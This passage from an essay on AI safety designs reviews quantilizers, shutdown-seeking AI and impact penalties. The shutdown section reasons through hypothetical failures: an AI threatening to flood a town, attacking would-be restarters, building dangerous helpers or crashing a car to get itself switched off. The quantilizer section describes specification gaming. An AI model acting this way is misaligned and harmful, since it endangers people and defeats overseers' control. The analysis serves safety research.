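The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it isn't enough for people's actions to turn out well on average. For example, the quietest 1 percent of nights might have been quiet because someone had disconnected the patients' alarms, while on all the other nights the staff answered alarms and saved many lives. The average night would have gone very well, but the quantilizer would copy only the disastrous ones. *Parametrically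 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules, including quantilizers that draw from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. Drawing at random provides no safety unless dangerous options are already rare.

The bound also covers only one choice, so the risk builds up over many. This is worse if a catastrophe takes several steps and the AI quantilizes each step separately. Over three steps, the factor of 100 becomes $100^3$, or a million, so a sequence that people would follow one time in a million might become certain. The AI can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a whole policy this way.

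Perhaps the most serious limitation is that difficult tasks need a small $q$. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, the AI needs a $q$ of about one in a million to have a good chance of finding it. The bound then allows a one-in-a-million catastrophe to happen with certainty. Quantilizers therefore seem best suited to work that people already do fairly well.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks by the designers' true standard. Imitating people worked somewhat better still on the other two tasks, but on the robot task it was clearly beaten by a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, trained on roughly the best 38 of 3,835 human attempts. The experiments were small, and according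 to a reply in Forethought's discussion of risk-averse AI, how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

### An AI that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If it could reach its off button, it would press it and be useless, so the developers put the button out of reach. They might lock the button in a safe and open the safe once the AI has done enough work.

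One argument for this design is that the goal is easy to state. Developers could define shutdown as a fall in the AI's computing below some level, and reward it in training for pressing a button, whereas nobody knows how to define human flourishing. The AI also can't keep checking that it has met the goal, because it has shut down. The design also acts as a tripwire that reveals hidden abilities. If the safe has an electronic lock and the AI secretly learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, and its developers will find out what it can do.

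But the AI may find it easier to make people shut it down than to break into a safe. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might annoy or scare them into doing so. An AI that has to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones, and one that runs a dam could threaten to flood a town. They answer that the developers can switch the AI off, learn from the failure and build a better environment. For example, the developers could respond to bad behaviour by slowly reducing the AI's computing power to just above the level that counts as shutdown, so that it shuts down later than if it had done its work. This is a good answer when the failure is a disturbing picture, but a threat to flood a town is harder to learn from safely, since the AI might carry it out to show that it is serious.

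Restarts are another problem. Say the AI scores 1 if it stays off forever and 0 otherwise, and expects its developers to restart it with probability $r$. Pressing the button is then worth $1 - r$. It could instead try to disable everyone who might restart it before it presses the button. If that works with probability $s$, and failure means that people keep it running, it prefers the attack when

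$$s > 1 - r$$

Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to press its shutdown button rather than attack people, because people might stop an attack and leave it running. They are right if a restart is unlikely, but a company that sells the AI's work will want to switch it back on. If the probability of a restart, $r$, is 0.99, a 2 percent chance of a successful attack is enough to make attacking the better option for the AI.

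An AI that only wanted to be off once, however briefly, wouldn't mind being restarted. But training might instead produce an AI that wants to be shut down as many times as possible. Goldstein and Robinson also mention an AI that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself. Such an AI might try to destroy the whole world to keep them all off. Of these designs, this one comes closest to the AI in the speculation, but it would still have no reason to remove a distant star unless it thought someone there might build another copy.

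The AI could also build helpers to finish its work sooner, and those helpers might have dangerous goals. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would worry about unsafe helpers just as human designers do, so it would probably build ones that also seek shutdown. This seems too optimistic, because an AI that cares only about its own shutdown has a reason to avoid helpers that would delay its shutdown or switch it back on, but no reason to care what they do to anyone else once it is off.

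### Doing nothing on a winding road

All these designs make assumptions about doing nothing. Doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is when an indifferent machine leaves a dam's floodgates shut. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash.

An impact penalty needs a default that is safe at every moment. If an AI is driving a car and the default leads to a crash, the AI can spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the penalty also counts gains in ability, as Turner and colleagues' does, even keeping the car on the road can count as a large change. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but say it is hard to define a default that works for every task. The Scientist AI's guardrail has a similar weakness, since it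 relies on it being safe to withhold an answer.

A satisficer treats doing nothing like any other option. When driving a car, it steers if a crash would make it miss its target, but if the target specifies only an arrival time, it may frighten cyclists on the way. A quantilizer lets go of the wheel about as often as the best of the drivers it learned from, so it will rarely do so if those drivers were good.

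The shutdown-seeking AI has the opposite problem. Its designers assume that switching off is harmless, but when the AI is driving, that is true only once the car has stopped. If a crash would permanently destroy its computer, the AI has a reason to drive off the road.
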